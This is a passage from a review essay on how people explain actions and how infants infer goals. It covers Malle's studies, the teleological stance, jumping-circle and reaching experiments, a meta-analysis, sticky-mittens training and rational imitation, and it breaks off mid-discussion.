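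This is strong evidence that Malle's categories capture something the older ones miss. But all the studies came from the laboratory that developed the theory and the coding scheme, and all the participants were North American. The researchers suggest that people in more collectivist societies might explain the actions of fellow group members much as they explain their own actions.

The cause of these differences is less clear. Knowing someone well did not lead people to give more reasons for her actions, but wanting to make her look good apparently did. When the researchers asked 14 listeners to create a positive impression of the storyteller, the gap in reasons shrank from 1.03 to 0.20, although the increase in the listeners' reasons narrowly missed statistical significance. These listeners were strangers to the storytellers, so observers may often be able to work out someone's reasons but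 not bother to.

The preference for citing other people's desires did not change when listeners tried to make the storyteller look good. It disappeared only in the study of conflicts, among students explaining the behaviour of a friend, parent or partner. Malle and his colleagues suggest that people cite someone's beliefs when they both know that person and want to present them well. They base this on a comparison of separate studies, and say a single experiment should test it.

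### How quickly people infer goals, beliefs and traits

Observers may also favour desires because they are easier to infer. Malle and Holbrook (2012), in *Is There a Hierarchy of Social Inferences?*, compared how often and how fast people infer whether an action is intentional, what the agent wants and thinks, and what her personality is like. Earlier studies had mostly examined one of these inferences at a time, using behaviours chosen to elicit it. Many social psychologists believed that observers infer traits first, and some held that observers need to know something about a person's traits before they can infer her goals.

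Malle and Holbrook used 36 behaviours: 12 from research on traits, 11 from research on goals, one more goal behaviour that they added, and 12 chosen to represent everyday life. Students read a sentence describing a behaviour for five seconds and then saw a cue such as "GOAL?" or "PERSONALITY?". They pressed a key to say whether the behaviour had revealed the agent's goal or personality, and if it had, they said aloud what it was. Later studies used videos. In the last study, students knew in advance what to look for and stopped the video as soon as they noticed it.

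| Inference | Said yes (sentences) | Time to say yes (sentences) | Time to say yes (videos) | Time to stop the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action was intentional | 84% | 1.57 s | 1.33 s | 3.53 s |
| What the agent wanted | 82% | 1.64 s | 1.30 s | 3.60 s |
| What the agent was thinking | 69% | 1.70 s | 1.42 s | 3.92 s |
| The agent's personality | 46% | 1.80 s | 1.53 s | 4.60 s |

People judged intentionality and desire about equally fast, beliefs more slowly, and personality most slowly. Children come to understand these concepts in a similar order, with desires in their second year, beliefs in their fourth, and personality no earlier than their sixth or seventh. The gap between beliefs and personality is the least certain part of the order. When Malle and Holbrook replaced the cue "THINKING?" with "AWAREOF?", the share of students who inferred a belief fell to 54 per cent, against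 51 per cent for personality, and the two inferences took about the same time.

People can judge an action intentional as quickly as they can identify the desire behind it, even though desire is part of the concept of intentional action. Malle and Holbrook think that people normally rely on cues such as how the action looks, the meaning of the verb, or a familiar routine, rather than checking each part of the concept. As Malle had argued in his work on mindreading, an observer who judges an action intentional this way knows that some desire and some belief lie behind it, and can then look for them.

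People do not assume that every action is intentional, however. The students in Malle and Holbrook's study took 1.36 seconds to judge that an unintentional behaviour was not intentional, and 1.55 seconds to judge that an intentional one was. *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) similarly reports that participants responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions, and that time pressure did not make them more likely to call ambiguous actions intentional.

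These response times do not show that people infer a trait from a belief, or a belief from a desire. People could be making all the inferences at once, with some taking longer because they need more evidence. Watching a woman walk round one hedge may be enough to tell where she is going, but it is weak evidence of whether she is cautious in general.

### The case for keeping traits and situations

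Malle's own data offer some support for the person–situation contrast. In the 20 older studies that analysed explanations in people's own words, the classic asymmetry averaged 0.32, and it was 0.42 in the ten that examined only explanations by people close to the actor. Both effects are modest but well above zero. The six newer studies also used people's own words but did not reliably find the asymmetry, and Malle and his colleagues do not fully explain the discrepancy.

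People also infer traits more often when the behaviour is revealing. In Malle and Holbrook's first study, students inferred a personality trait from 70 per cent of the behaviours taken from trait research, compared with 36 per cent of the everyday ones. With the behaviours from trait research, they inferred traits about as quickly as desires and beliefs. Psychologists who thought that people infer traits quickly were therefore right about the behaviours they had studied. But when students had to stop a video, they took about a second longer to notice a trait than a desire, even for these behaviours.

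Morris and Mason (2009), in *Intentionality in intuitive versus analytic processing*, question how sharply people divide their explanations of intentional and unintentional behaviour. Drawing on brain research, they argue that intuitive and analytic thinking both distinguish the two kinds of behaviour, but do so differently and lead to different explanations. If so, the explanations people write after some thought, which are most of what Malle's coders classify, may differ from how people understand an action as they watch it.

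Traits may also matter more for predicting behaviour than for explaining it. Knowing the woman's goal helps the neighbour predict her route to the gate, but knowing that she is cautious also helps him guess how she will drive on an icy road. In the studies of explanation, participants explained why someone had acted, so the results provide little evidence of how much people rely on traits to predict what someone will do next.

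## Can an observer see a goal without attributing a mind?

On Malle's account, a neighbour who says that the woman walked round the hedge "to get to the gate" has attributed a desire to her, even though he left out the word "wanted". The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra propose instead that an observer can relate the walk to the gate and the hedge without considering what the woman thinks or wants. They think infants do this before they can explain actions by beliefs and desires. Gergely and Csibra call this way of interpreting actions the teleological stance.

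### How the three elements fit together

Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant?* describes an interpretation with three elements: an action, a goal state, and the situational constraints, meaning the physical facts that limit what the agent can do. In the garden, these are the woman's walk, her being at the gate, and the hedge. All three are in the world, not in her mind, although the goal state is still in the future while she walks.

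The principle of rational action connects them. It is the assumption that actions serve to bring about future states, and that agents do this by the most efficient action the situation allows. An observer can use it to test whether being at the gate is the goal of the woman's walk round the hedge. The interpretation passes because walking round is the most efficient way to get there. If the hedge had a wide gap and she still took the long way, the interpretation would fail, and the observer would have to find another goal or stop treating the walk as a means to anything.

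The principle also lets an observer infer the action, the goal or the constraints from the other two. An observer who knows that the woman is heading for the gate and that the hedge has gone can predict that she will walk straight there. Someone who sees her walk around the end of the hedge before a shed blocks the view can infer that she is heading for the gate. And if a wall hides the lawn and an observer sees only her head, moving in a wide curve towards the gate, the observer can infer that something is in her way.

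Csibra and Gergely use the question of why the chicken crossed the road to explain how explaining an action by its goal differs from explaining it by a cause. "To get to the other side" refers to a state that comes after the crossing, and people accept the answer if that state justifies the crossing. "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to a state that existed beforehand, as a cause would. Yet people judge this answer as they do the first, by whether wanting to be on the other side makes the crossing sensible. They don't check whether such a desire would make a chicken cross. Csibra and Gergely conclude that explaining an action by a desire takes two steps, in which the observer first works out the goal and then attributes a desire for it to the agent. On their theory, infants can take the first step without the second.

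### The circle that jumped

The 1995 experiment with the jumping circle tested whether infants can predict a new action from a known goal and a changed situation. Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, a psychology thesis that reviews this research, writes that before the jump the 12-month-olds saw the two circles expand and contract in turn, and saw the small one move up to the rectangle, stop and go back. Adults who watched the film readily described the jump as a way of getting past an obstacle.

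Once the rectangle was gone, the infants looked longer at the old jump than at the new straight approach. According to Gergely, the straight approach did not renew their interest at all, although they had never seen it before. They seem to have taken it as more of the same behaviour.

A control group watched the same jump with the rectangle standing behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. The small circle could have gone straight to the large one, so the jump was unnecessary. When the rectangle disappeared, these infants looked equally long at the jump and the straight approach. Both groups saw identical test films, so the first group's result cannot be due to a jump over empty space looking odd.

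Gergely argues that the control group could not see the jump as a means of reaching the large circle, so they had no expectation about what the small circle would do next. This is harder to establish than the main result because it relies on finding no difference in a small sample. Infants also tend to look longer at anything new, so one might have expected the control group to look longer at the straight approach.

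Wik describes a later experiment by Liu and Spelke that complicates the explanation further. Six-month-olds watched an agent make high jumps with nothing in its way. If the path was still clear at test, they did not distinguish between another high jump and a lower one. But if a low barrier had been added, they looked longer at the high jump, which was higher than the agent needed. So infants who have seen an agent act wastefully may still expect it to act efficiently when an obstacle appears. Wik suggests that a wasteful action makes infants less inclined to look for a goal but doesn't lead them to rule one out.

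### Do infants just expect the shortest path?

Csibra and Gergely argue against the suggestion that infants expect things to take the shortest path without considering goals. They reply that a path can only be the shortest path to somewhere. An infant who expects the small circle to take the shortest path to the large one is already treating the large circle as the end point of the movement.

This reply doesn't show that infants consider anything except distance, so Csibra and Gergely also cite experiments in which other factors matter. Infants treat a sequence of actions as more efficient if it has fewer steps. They also don't necessarily favour the shorter of two routes if the agent would have to squeeze through a narrow opening. The control group is also evidence against a simple distance rule, because infants who expected everything to take the shortest path should have looked longer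 at the jump wherever the rectangle had been.

Distance probably matters a great deal to young infants. To estimate effort properly, they would need to know how bodies move and how much energy each movement takes. Csibra and Gergely think that infants instead rely on what they can already judge, such as the length of a route, the number of steps and whether a solid object is in the way. As a result, infants may expect a person to do something physically impossible because it would be the most efficient way to reach the goal.

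### The Premacks' criticism

David and Ann James Premack accepted the results but thought that rationality had no place in explaining them. In *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* (1997), they argued that infants attribute a goal when they notice that an object keeps moving in one direction, that there is a target at the end of its path, and that it moves more often or more intensely than usual. Infants then expect the object to adjust its movements appropriately. If the target moves to the right, the object should turn right, and if a barrier disappears, the object should stop taking the path over it.

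The Premacks call this ability motor competence. They compare it to the ability of a rat that has learned to swim through a flooded maze and runs through it once the water has drained. They say the switch to running would not surprise an infant, although it was a serious problem for behaviourists, who thought the rat had learned to associate the maze with swimming movements. The rat can run without having a belief about running, and an infant doesn't need to attribute one to it. In the Premacks' view, rationality concerns whether well-informed adults act on their preferences, and perhaps whether those preferences are sensible.

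The Premacks also think the theory leaves no room for irrational agents, since infants would attribute intentions only to rational objects. They ask how efficient an action has to be. A ball might clear a hill with height to spare, or turn two somersaults on the way over. A little man might walk towards his target while cleaning his glasses and not looking where he is going. The Premacks doubt that any theory can predict which of these an infant would see as pursuing a goal.

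Gergely and Csibra (1997), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, reply that the control group shows a problem with relying on features of the movement. The small circle followed the same path to the same target in both conditions, so the Premacks' theory predicts that both groups of infants would attribute the same goal to it. Only the position of the rectangle differed, and it mattered because it determined whether the jump was efficient. The Premacks could reply that infants also expect appropriate adjustments, but their theory does not explain what makes an adjustment appropriate. Gergely and Csibra suspect that "appropriate" just means "rational".

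The Premacks proposed a simpler test, in which the target moves and the object either follows it or continues along its old path. Gergely and Csibra object that infants might look longer when the object fails to follow just because they have learned to associate the end of its movement with the target. Longer looking when the object follows the target would not help either, because a researcher could say that the infants had taken the target's original location to be the goal.

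Gergely and Csibra say that observers judge the rationality of an action, not of the agent as a whole, though they admit that the 1995 paper was unclear about this. If George stumbles, people stop treating that movement as a means to a goal. They would call George himself irrational only if most of what he did made no sense.

The control group makes this a good reply to the claim that features of the movement are enough. The argument over the word "rational" matters less, especially as Gergely and Csibra allow that for infants the most rational route may just be the shortest one. The Premacks' question about somersaults is still open. Wik asked much the same thing 24 years later, namely how large a detour has to be before infants stop seeing a goal.

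### Unseen goals, hidden obstacles and failed reaches

Infants in the 1995 experiment could see the goal and the obstacle. *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (Csibra, Biro and colleagues, 2003) tested whether infants can infer either one when it is hidden.

In their first experiment, a large ball followed a small one towards two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. The small ball went through the gap and left the screen. The large ball was too big for the gap, so it went round the obstacles and then left the screen too. The infants never saw how the chase ended, but according to Wik, the 12-month-olds expected it to end in contact. They therefore seem to have inferred that the large ball was trying to catch the small one.

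In the second experiment, infants watched an object jump on its way to a goal while a screen hid the space it was jumping over. When the experimenters removed the screen and there was nothing behind it, the 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump, as though they had assumed there must be an obstacle.

Nine-month-olds failed both tasks, although infants of that age expect the straight approach when they have seen everything in the original display. Csibra and colleagues attribute the change between 9 and 12 months to infants' growing ability to infer what they have not seen. If so, infants may have the principle of rational action before they can use it to fill in a missing element. Southgate and Csibra (2009) found that 13-month-olds could infer the outcome of an unfinished action after seeing it just once, so infants may not need the many repetitions shown in the chase experiment.

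Failed actions separate the goal from the outcome more clearly, because the outcome the agent was trying to achieve never happens. In an experiment by Brandone and Wellman (2009), which Wik describes, infants of 8, 10 and 12 months watched a person reach over a barrier for a ball. Some infants saw the person grasp the ball, and others saw the attempt fail. After the barrier was gone, 10- and 12-month-olds looked longer when the hand still took the roundabout path, whether they had seen the person succeed or fail. Eight-month-olds did so only if they had seen the person succeed.

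From about 10 months, infants can attribute a goal that the action never achieved, so they can't have learned the goal just by noticing what followed the reach. Younger infants may still need to see the outcome. Wik thinks the older infants may have attributed an intention to the person. Brandone and Wellman propose that this ability might develop from an earlier, non-mentalistic one. But infants may not need an idea of intention to understand a failed reach. The teleological stance relates actions to future states that may not come about, so infants could compare the reach with a possible state of the world in which the hand has the ball.

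### How strong is the evidence overall?

Wik pooled 15 papers covering 1,020 infants between 3 and 15 months old. In the 36 experimental conditions, 737 infants first saw an efficient action. They then looked longer at an inefficient action than at an efficient one, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. In the 17 control conditions, the other 283 infants first saw an inefficient action, and their average difference was -0.07, which is not distinguishable from zero. Pooling the studies should have revealed a preference for novelty even if each was too small to detect it, so this result supports the view that infants in the control conditions are not simply responding to what is new.

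The effect in the experimental conditions was larger in older infants, though not in a steady progression:

| Age in months | Average effect (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.19 | 0.158 |
| 6–7 | 0.57 | 0.042 |
| 8–10 | 0.32 | < 0.001 |
| 12–14 | 0.83 | < 0.001 |

Wik tentatively links the high figure for the oldest group to a developmental change that other researchers place at around 9 months. However, two very large effects may have raised that figure, and the estimates for the youngest infants come from studies with quite different designs, some of which let the infants practice the action first.

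The average of 0.43 is probably too high. The experimental conditions had only about 20 infants each, and two statistical tests indicated that small studies with weak results were missing. The control conditions had a similar problem in the other direction, because the smallest studies reported the strongest preferences for the new, efficient action. Correcting for both problems would bring the experimental and control results closer together. Wik included only peer-reviewed papers, so probably missed some unpublished null results.

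Effects also varied more than chance would explain, from -0.42 to 2.75. For most conditions, Wik had to estimate the correlation between infants' looking times at the two test events. This estimate affects the calculated effect sizes, but using a lower one barely changed the average effect.

Wik's figure is consistent with the average of 0.29 that Kunin and colleagues found for unexpected events of all kinds. But Kunin and colleagues found smaller effects in studies of older infants, whereas Wik found larger ones. Wik's age trend therefore seems unlikely to come from a general increase in how infants respond to surprising events. It may have to do with how infants understand actions, or with the small number of studies in each age group.

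### From the intentional stance to the teleological stance

None of these experiments shows whether infants attribute mental states. The title of the 1995 paper described 12-month-olds as taking "the intentional stance", Dennett's term for predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. The Premacks therefore understood the researchers to think they had found evidence that infants reason about beliefs and desires. Gergely and Csibra point out that the paper had denied this, saying that an infant could relate an action to a goal without attributing any representation of that goal to the agent. According to the paper, the infant's own knowledge of the situation could take the place of the beliefs that adults use to explain actions.

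Even so, they accepted that the name might have been misleading and replaced it with "teleological stance". To expect the small circle to go straight, an infant in the experiment must consider where the two circles are and whether anything stands between them, but need not consider whether the small circle knows that the rectangle has gone.

Someone taking the intentional stance explains an action by desires and beliefs, instead of the goal states and actual constraints used in the teleological stance. Gergely and Csibra hold that the same principle of rational action connects these elements in both stances. The two stances lead to different predictions only when the agent is pretending or is mistaken about the situation, like the woman who does not know that the hedge is gone.

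### Do beliefs and desires grow out of goals?

Csibra and Gergely set out four ways infants' understanding of goals might relate to how children later explain actions by beliefs and desires. The two might be unrelated. Infants might attribute desires all along, so that explaining an action by its goal is just a shorter way of explaining it by mental states. Infants might understand mental states first and derive goals from them. Csibra and Gergely favour the fourth possibility, that children develop explanations by beliefs and desires from an earlier understanding of goals.

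They find it implausible that the two are unrelated. People who accept one answer about the chicken usually accept the other too, and observers often work out what someone wants from what the action would achieve. They also reject the idea that infants derive goals from mental states. In 1998, the earliest evidence for understanding goals came from 9-month-olds, who were much younger than any children shown to explain actions by mental causes. Infants who cannot yet talk also have few ways to find out what someone intends other than working out the goal of the action.

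Csibra and Gergely conceded that the experiments couldn't rule out that infants were attributing desires. They suggested testing children with autism, who often have difficulty with tasks that require attributing mental states. If understanding a goal were an abbreviated way of attributing a desire, these children should also have difficulty with the jumping circle. Csibra and Gergely predicted that they would not, but nobody had yet run the experiment.

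Csibra and Gergely favour the view that children extend the teleological stance to cover cases where it fails. To make sense of the woman's detour after the hedge has gone, a child imagines a garden that still has a hedge, where walking round is efficient, and treats that garden as something the woman represents. Csibra and Gergely compare this to the way mathematicians introduced imaginary numbers so that every real number would have a square root. Just as people can still use real numbers for most purposes, they can still judge most actions against the world as it is.

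The extension also gives children new ways to influence people. A child who understands only goals and constraints can change what someone does by getting in the way. Once she understands beliefs and desires, she can also tell the person something, make a promise or plead.

### The case from early belief tracking

Later research weakened the argument from timing. In a 2005 experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon, 15-month-olds seemed to expect a person to look for an object where she falsely believed it to be. Kovács and colleagues reported in 2010 that even 7-month-olds are sensitive to what another person has seen. *Psychological reasoning in infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) reviews two decades of such research as evidence about how adults' ability to infer mental states begins. If infants can track beliefs at 7 months, there is little reason to think they understand only goals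 for most of their first year.

Csibra and Gergely have since accepted that infants can attribute representational mental states in their first year. They are less sure whether infants that young use this ability to interpret goal-directed actions, since the two abilities may exist separately. They think experience with actions could teach infants when to consider the agent's beliefs.

A richer form of teleology could also explain the belief experiments. An infant might treat what a person has had the chance to see as one more constraint on what she can do, like a wall, without thinking of a belief as something inside her that causes her to act. Both accounts predict that infants will look longer when someone acts on information she never had, so the disagreement is difficult to settle with looking times. Attempts to repeat several of the infant belief experiments have also had mixed results.

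The evidence therefore supports part of the theory better than the rest. Infants could succeed on the goal experiments without attributing a mind, and efficiency affects their expectations whether or not they attribute one. But the experiments don't show that infants watching these films lack the idea of a mental state, or that they acquire it by extending their understanding of goals.

### Facts as reasons

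People may not outgrow the teleological stance. The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler argue that people often explain actions by the facts that made them sensible, rather than by the agent's mental states. If a woman turns on the sprinkler because the plants are dry, someone can understand her action by seeing that dry plants are a good reason for it. On their view, young children rely entirely on such facts. A three-year-old who is asked where a boy will look for chocolate that someone moved while he was away says that he will look in the new place, because that is where he has reason to go. Csibra and Gergely similarly think that observers, adults as well as infants, seldom need to consider beliefs.

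The wording of explanations can't decide between Perner and Roessler's account and Malle's, because under both, people would leave out "she thought" when they share the belief. On Malle's account, a speaker who says "because the plants were dry" still attributes a belief to the woman, whereas on Perner and Roessler's, the speaker can explain her action by the dry plants alone. Malle and Holbrook's finding that people identify what someone is thinking more slowly than what she wants is compatible with either account. Deciding between them would require measuring whether people spontaneously represent a belief they have no reason to doubt.

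### Can one person have two conflicting goals?

An action can fit a goal without either belonging to a particular person. But knowing which goals are a person's own helps predict what she will do next, and people assume that one person's goals at any moment are more or less consistent. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (Mascaro and Kovács, 2026) tested whether 9-month-olds make this assumption.

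Infants watched two gloved hands, one white and one black, while a screen hid whoever they belonged to. The white hand collected three toy blocks and lined them up. It then reached for a fourth, but the black hand grabbed its wrist and held it back. In the baseline condition, the experimenters edited out the fourth block, so the white hand reached towards nothing and the black hand was not obviously stopping it from doing anything. Finally, the screen lifted to reveal either one person wearing both gloves or two people wearing one each.

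The first study had 16 infants in each condition. In the baseline condition, infants looked longer at two people (15.0 seconds) than at one (11.2 seconds), probably because there was more to see. After watching one hand thwart the other, infants looked at two people and at one for about the same time (10.4 and 10.8 seconds). This suggests that watching the conflict made seeing only one person more surprising, although the baseline preference for two people makes the result hard to interpret.

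Mascaro and Kovács therefore ran a second, preregistered study with 32 infants, in which the screen always lifted to reveal one person. Infants looked at her for an average of 14.6 seconds after the hands had come into conflict and 9.7 seconds after the baseline film. They had looked about equally long at the corresponding scenes before they saw the hands move. However, the difference appeared only among infants who saw the conflict first. Those who saw the baseline film first had already learned that one person could be wearing both gloves, which may have made them less surprised the second time.

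Infants might have assumed that one person is unlikely to want both to get the block and not to get it, or that people choose actions that help them reach their goals, which holding back one's own hand does not. Mascaro and Kovács say their data cannot separate these explanations. The second is close to the principle of rational action, applied to everything a person is doing at once. Either way, infants have to connect goals with individuals, because two hands in conflict are surprising only if they belong to the same person. That takes more than judging a single action against its surroundings, but it doesn't require infants to represent beliefs.

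Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether infants attribute beliefs. Forty 15-month-olds looked for a toy in one of two boxes after seeing two pointing gestures, one to each box. When the same person pointed twice, saying "Oh!" before the second gesture, 27 infants went to the box she pointed to second. When two people pointed to different boxes, only 16 went to the box pointed to second, which is no different from chance. So the infants were not just following the most recent gesture. They may have thought that the first person had changed her mind about where the toy was. Or they may have assumed only that her second message replaced her first, much as they might assume that someone who turns round is now going somewhere else.

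## Do infants find goals through efficiency, past outcomes or their own movements?

Someone who watches a friend pour water from a bottle into a cup cannot tell the goal from the pouring alone. The friend may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. Csibra and Gergely call this an inverse problem, because the evidence fits too many answers, and compare it to vision. Countless arrangements of solid objects would produce the same flat image on the retina, so the visual system has to make assumptions, for example that light comes from above. That assumption is usually right, though it can fail under artificial lighting. Infants also need an assumption to find the goal of an action, and Csibra and Gergely describe three mechanisms that each rely on a different one.

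### Three mechanisms

Action-effect associations and teleological reasoning led to the two different readings of the woman's walk round the hedge. An infant might also use simulation, which draws on her own ability to act. An observer who simulates predicts what someone will do by working out what she herself would do in the same position, and finds the person's goal by asking what desire would make her act that way. The idea gained support when researchers discovered mirror neurons in monkeys, brain cells that respond in a similar way when the monkey performs an action and when it watches one.

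The table applies each mechanism to the woman in the garden, after someone has removed the hedge.

| Mechanism | Assumption | Prediction for the woman's next walk | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-effect association | Agents bring about the same effect in the same way as before | She takes the old detour | New actions, and effects nobody aims at, such as the sweat of a man running for a bus |
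| Simulation | The agent has the observer's abilities and preferences | She walks straight to the gate, as the observer would | Non-human agents, and actions the observer cannot perform |
| Teleological reasoning | Agents reach their goals efficiently | She walks straight to the gate, because that is now the best way | Observers who know too little about the agent or the situation |

Only some of these mechanisms also let an observer discover a goal that is new to her. Suppose a friend pours hot coffee from one cup to another, washes the empty cup in cold water, pours the coffee back and washes the other cup. An observer who has never seen this has no association to recall, and if she has never wanted to cool coffee this way, she will not find the goal by consulting her own desires. But if she knows that a cold cup absorbs heat, she can work out that cooling the coffee would justify the washing.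 Csibra and Gergely think humans need this ability to learn what unfamiliar tools are for.

Efficiency does not always identify one goal. Hammering a nail is a good way both to drive it in and to make sparks, so an observer needs other information, such as that the person is building a house, to tell which is the goal. Other actions, such as dancing, have no external result that could justify them. Schachner and Carey (2013) found that adults take the movements themselves to be the goal in such cases.

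Csibra and Gergely believe that people use all three mechanisms. An observer can make a quick guess from an association, check it by simulation or teleological reasoning, and store the answer as a new association. They think it is a mistake to ask which mechanism is the "real" basis of understanding goals, and that how much each contributes is a question for experiments.

Those experiments are hard to design. All three mechanisms predict that infants will succeed at a few tasks early and improve gradually, so the age at which infants succeed does little to show which mechanism they use. Simulation and teleological reasoning also tend to give the same predictions about people, who have bodies like the observer's and usually act efficiently. The jumping circle is better for telling these two apart, because simulation does not easily explain what infants expect of something that is not human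 and moves in a way they cannot.

### Reaching for one of two toys

The best-known evidence that infants use something other than efficiency comes from Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment, which Woo, Liu and Spelke describe in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*. Infants of 6 and 9 months repeatedly saw a person reach for one of two toys, such as a bear and a ball. The toys then switched places. Infants looked longer when the person reached to the same place for the other toy than when she reached to the new place for the same toy. They seem to have connected her reach with the toy rather than its location.

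Efficiency cannot explain this result, because nothing blocked the way to either toy. The infants' only evidence was which toy the person chose. Csibra and Gergely cite the experiment as evidence for action-effect associations.

Infants do not treat every contact this way. When the back of a person's hand dropped onto a toy, 5- and 9-month-olds did not expect her to go for the same toy again. However, *The pupil collaboration* (Sirois, Brisson and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2003 study in which 6-month-olds did attribute a goal to someone who pushed an object with the back of her hand, an unfamiliar action, provided there was a further cue such as a noticeable change in the object. This finding fits both accounts, because a striking effect may be easier to associate with an action and also gives the action an outcome that might justify it.

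Stephan Verschoor and Szilvia Biro tested how infants respond when a choice suggests a goal but the action is an inefficient way to reach it. Király, Csibra and Gergely, in *Beyond rational imitation*, count this experiment among the evidence for teleological reasoning. All 143 infants, aged 7 or 9 months, saw a hand take the same one of two toys several times. For one group, the toys were inside transparent boxes, and the hand took off a lid before taking the toy. For another, the toys were in front of the boxes, but the hand still took off the lid first. A third group saw no boxes, and the hand made the lid-lifting movements in the air.

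At test, the boxes were gone and the toys had changed places. Only the infants who had seen the hand open a box to get at the toy looked longer when the hand took the other toy. If infants relied on the choice alone, all three groups should have reacted the same way, because the hand had always chosen one toy over the other. The inefficient movements apparently stopped infants from treating the toy as the goal.

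Distraction from the toy does not fully explain the effect of the pointless movements, because infants who saw a hand open a box for no reason saw much the same movements as those who saw it open a box to get a toy. The infants who saw the box opened for no reason looked longer when the hand took the old toy, but only if that toy was the ball. Opening the box may have drawn their attention to one side of the stage, and they may have expected the hand to return there.

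### Infants who cannot reach yet

If infants understand actions by simulating them, they should have difficulty understanding actions they cannot perform. Three-month-olds cannot yet reach for and pick up objects, and in early studies they looked equally long at both of Woodward's test events. In 2005, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham gave infants of this age a few minutes' practice with "sticky mittens", whose Velcro surface let them pick up soft toys by batting at them. Afterwards, the infants looked longer when a person reached for the other toy, as older infants do.

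Practice may matter more than watching. Gerson and Woodward (2014), in *Learning from their own actions*, compared 30 three-month-olds who acted with 30 who only observed, and found a benefit only from acting. In a further study of 30 infants, the benefit did not extend broadly to a new context. According to Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, trained infants attribute a goal only to someone who wears the same mittens and touches the same toys they used. Such a narrow effect would be surprising if practice had taught them what a goal is.

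Infants seem to get more from the mittens than the practice could have taught them. In *First-Person Action Experience Reveals Sensitivity to Action Efficiency in Prereaching Infants* (Skerry, Carey and Spelke, 2013), three-month-olds who had practised with the mittens watched a person reach over a barrier for an object. When the barrier was gone, they looked longer if she still reached in a curve than if she reached straight. Their own practice had involved no barriers, so they must have already had some expectation of efficiency.

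Practice with the mittens teaches infants how it feels to reach, but it also shows them that touching a toy makes it move. Liu and colleagues suggest that three-month-olds find this hard to see when other people pick things up, because a ball's weight and the force of a grip are invisible. If so, untrained infants should do better when the effect of touching an object is obvious.

The researchers tested this with 152 three-month-olds who had no training. After seeing a gloved hand reach over a barrier and pick up a ball, infants looked about equally long at a curved reach (18.0 seconds) and a straight one (16.8 seconds) with the barrier gone. When the hand was bare, they looked slightly longer at the curved reach. The difference was much clearer when the ball lit up and made a sound as the gloved fingers touched it. Infants then looked at the curved reach for 15.4 seconds and the straight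 one for 12.4 seconds. A control group that saw the same curved reaches with the barrier out of the way from the start looked slightly longer at the straight reach.

In the last two experiments, which were preregistered, the hand sometimes stopped just short of the ball, which lit up half a second later. Infants who saw this gap had no preference for either reach, so a reach followed by an interesting effect was not enough to produce one. But a gap in space and time also makes an association harder to learn, so this result is not decisive evidence against associations. The findings are harder to reconcile with simulation, since none of these infants could reach for a ball or make one light up.

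Woo and colleagues used the same kind of effect in Woodward's task. They proposed that three-month-olds know a reach has a goal but are unsure whether the goal is a toy or a place. In the original task, the person always reaches for the same toy in the same place, so the evidence supports both possibilities. The table gives average looking times for 20 infants in the first experiment and 24 in each of the others.

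| What infants first saw | Reach to a different toy | Reach to a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Same toy, same place | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Same toy, two places | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Two toys, same place | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| Two toys, same place, with new arm paths at test | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |
| Hand falls on the same toy in two places | 11.4 s | 11.6 s |

Infants' interest depended on how the person had reached before. If she had kept reaching for one toy in different places, they were more interested when she changed toys, but if she had kept reaching to one place, they were more interested when she changed places. A preference for looking at familiar places would not explain both results.

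Infants could produce many of these results just by learning which feature stays the same, without any idea of a goal. The last experiment is the best evidence against this explanation, because infants formed no expectation even though the hand kept touching the same toy and the toy kept changing colour. However, the hand in that experiment fell passively, touched the toy with its back and belonged to a person who was looking away, and Woo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these differences mattered.

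Both sets of studies come from one Harvard research group, and they do not show that motor experience is useless. Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, describe two decades of findings that seem to conflict: infants expect efficient reaches toward particular objects after mittens training, but in some conditions they show the same expectations without the training. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2025), in *Advances in understanding the perception-production link*, still wrote of the role that infants' experience of acting "may play". The most reasonable reading is that infants can find some goals without being able to perform the action, and that acting for themselves can help them notice what an action achieves.

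Woo and colleagues also cite experiments in which infants watch a character try to climb a hill, something infants cannot do themselves, while others help or hinder it. Infants in the original study preferred the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) repeated the test in 37 laboratories with 567 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old. Forty-nine per cent of those who saw the helper and hinderer preferred the helper, no different from chance. The infants may have understood the climber's goal without preferring either character, but the hill experiments are now poor evidence that they understood it.

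### Turning on a lamp with the head

Imitation can also test the three mechanisms, because what infants copy can show what they learned from an action. In a 1988 study by Andrew Meltzoff, 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and touch a box with her forehead, which made it light up. A week later, two-thirds of them used their heads too, while none of the infants in a control group did so spontaneously.

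This is odd if infants expect people to act efficiently, because using a hand is easier. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, suggested that the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free and inferred that using her head must have some advantage. To test this, they had the adult pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. Only 21 per cent of infants then used their heads, compared with 69 per cent when her hands were free. All the infants in both groups also used their hands.

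Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011 that infants imitate an action when seeing it activates their own motor programme for it, which they call motor resonance. An infant who leans down to touch a lamp with her head puts her hands on the table for balance. The adult's posture had matched this only when her hands were free and resting on the table. In their own experiments, infants seldom imitated an adult who held her hands in the air, but often imitated one who had a soft ball in each hand. These results fit motor resonance better than the idea that infants consider whether the adult could have used her hands.

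Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, offered a simpler explanation. An adult wrapped in a blanket looks strange, and infants who are looking at the blanket may miss what she does with her head. The researchers tested 58 infants. For some, the adult put on the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played without using her hands, so that the infants got used to it. For others, her hands were free but two large red smileys were on the table.

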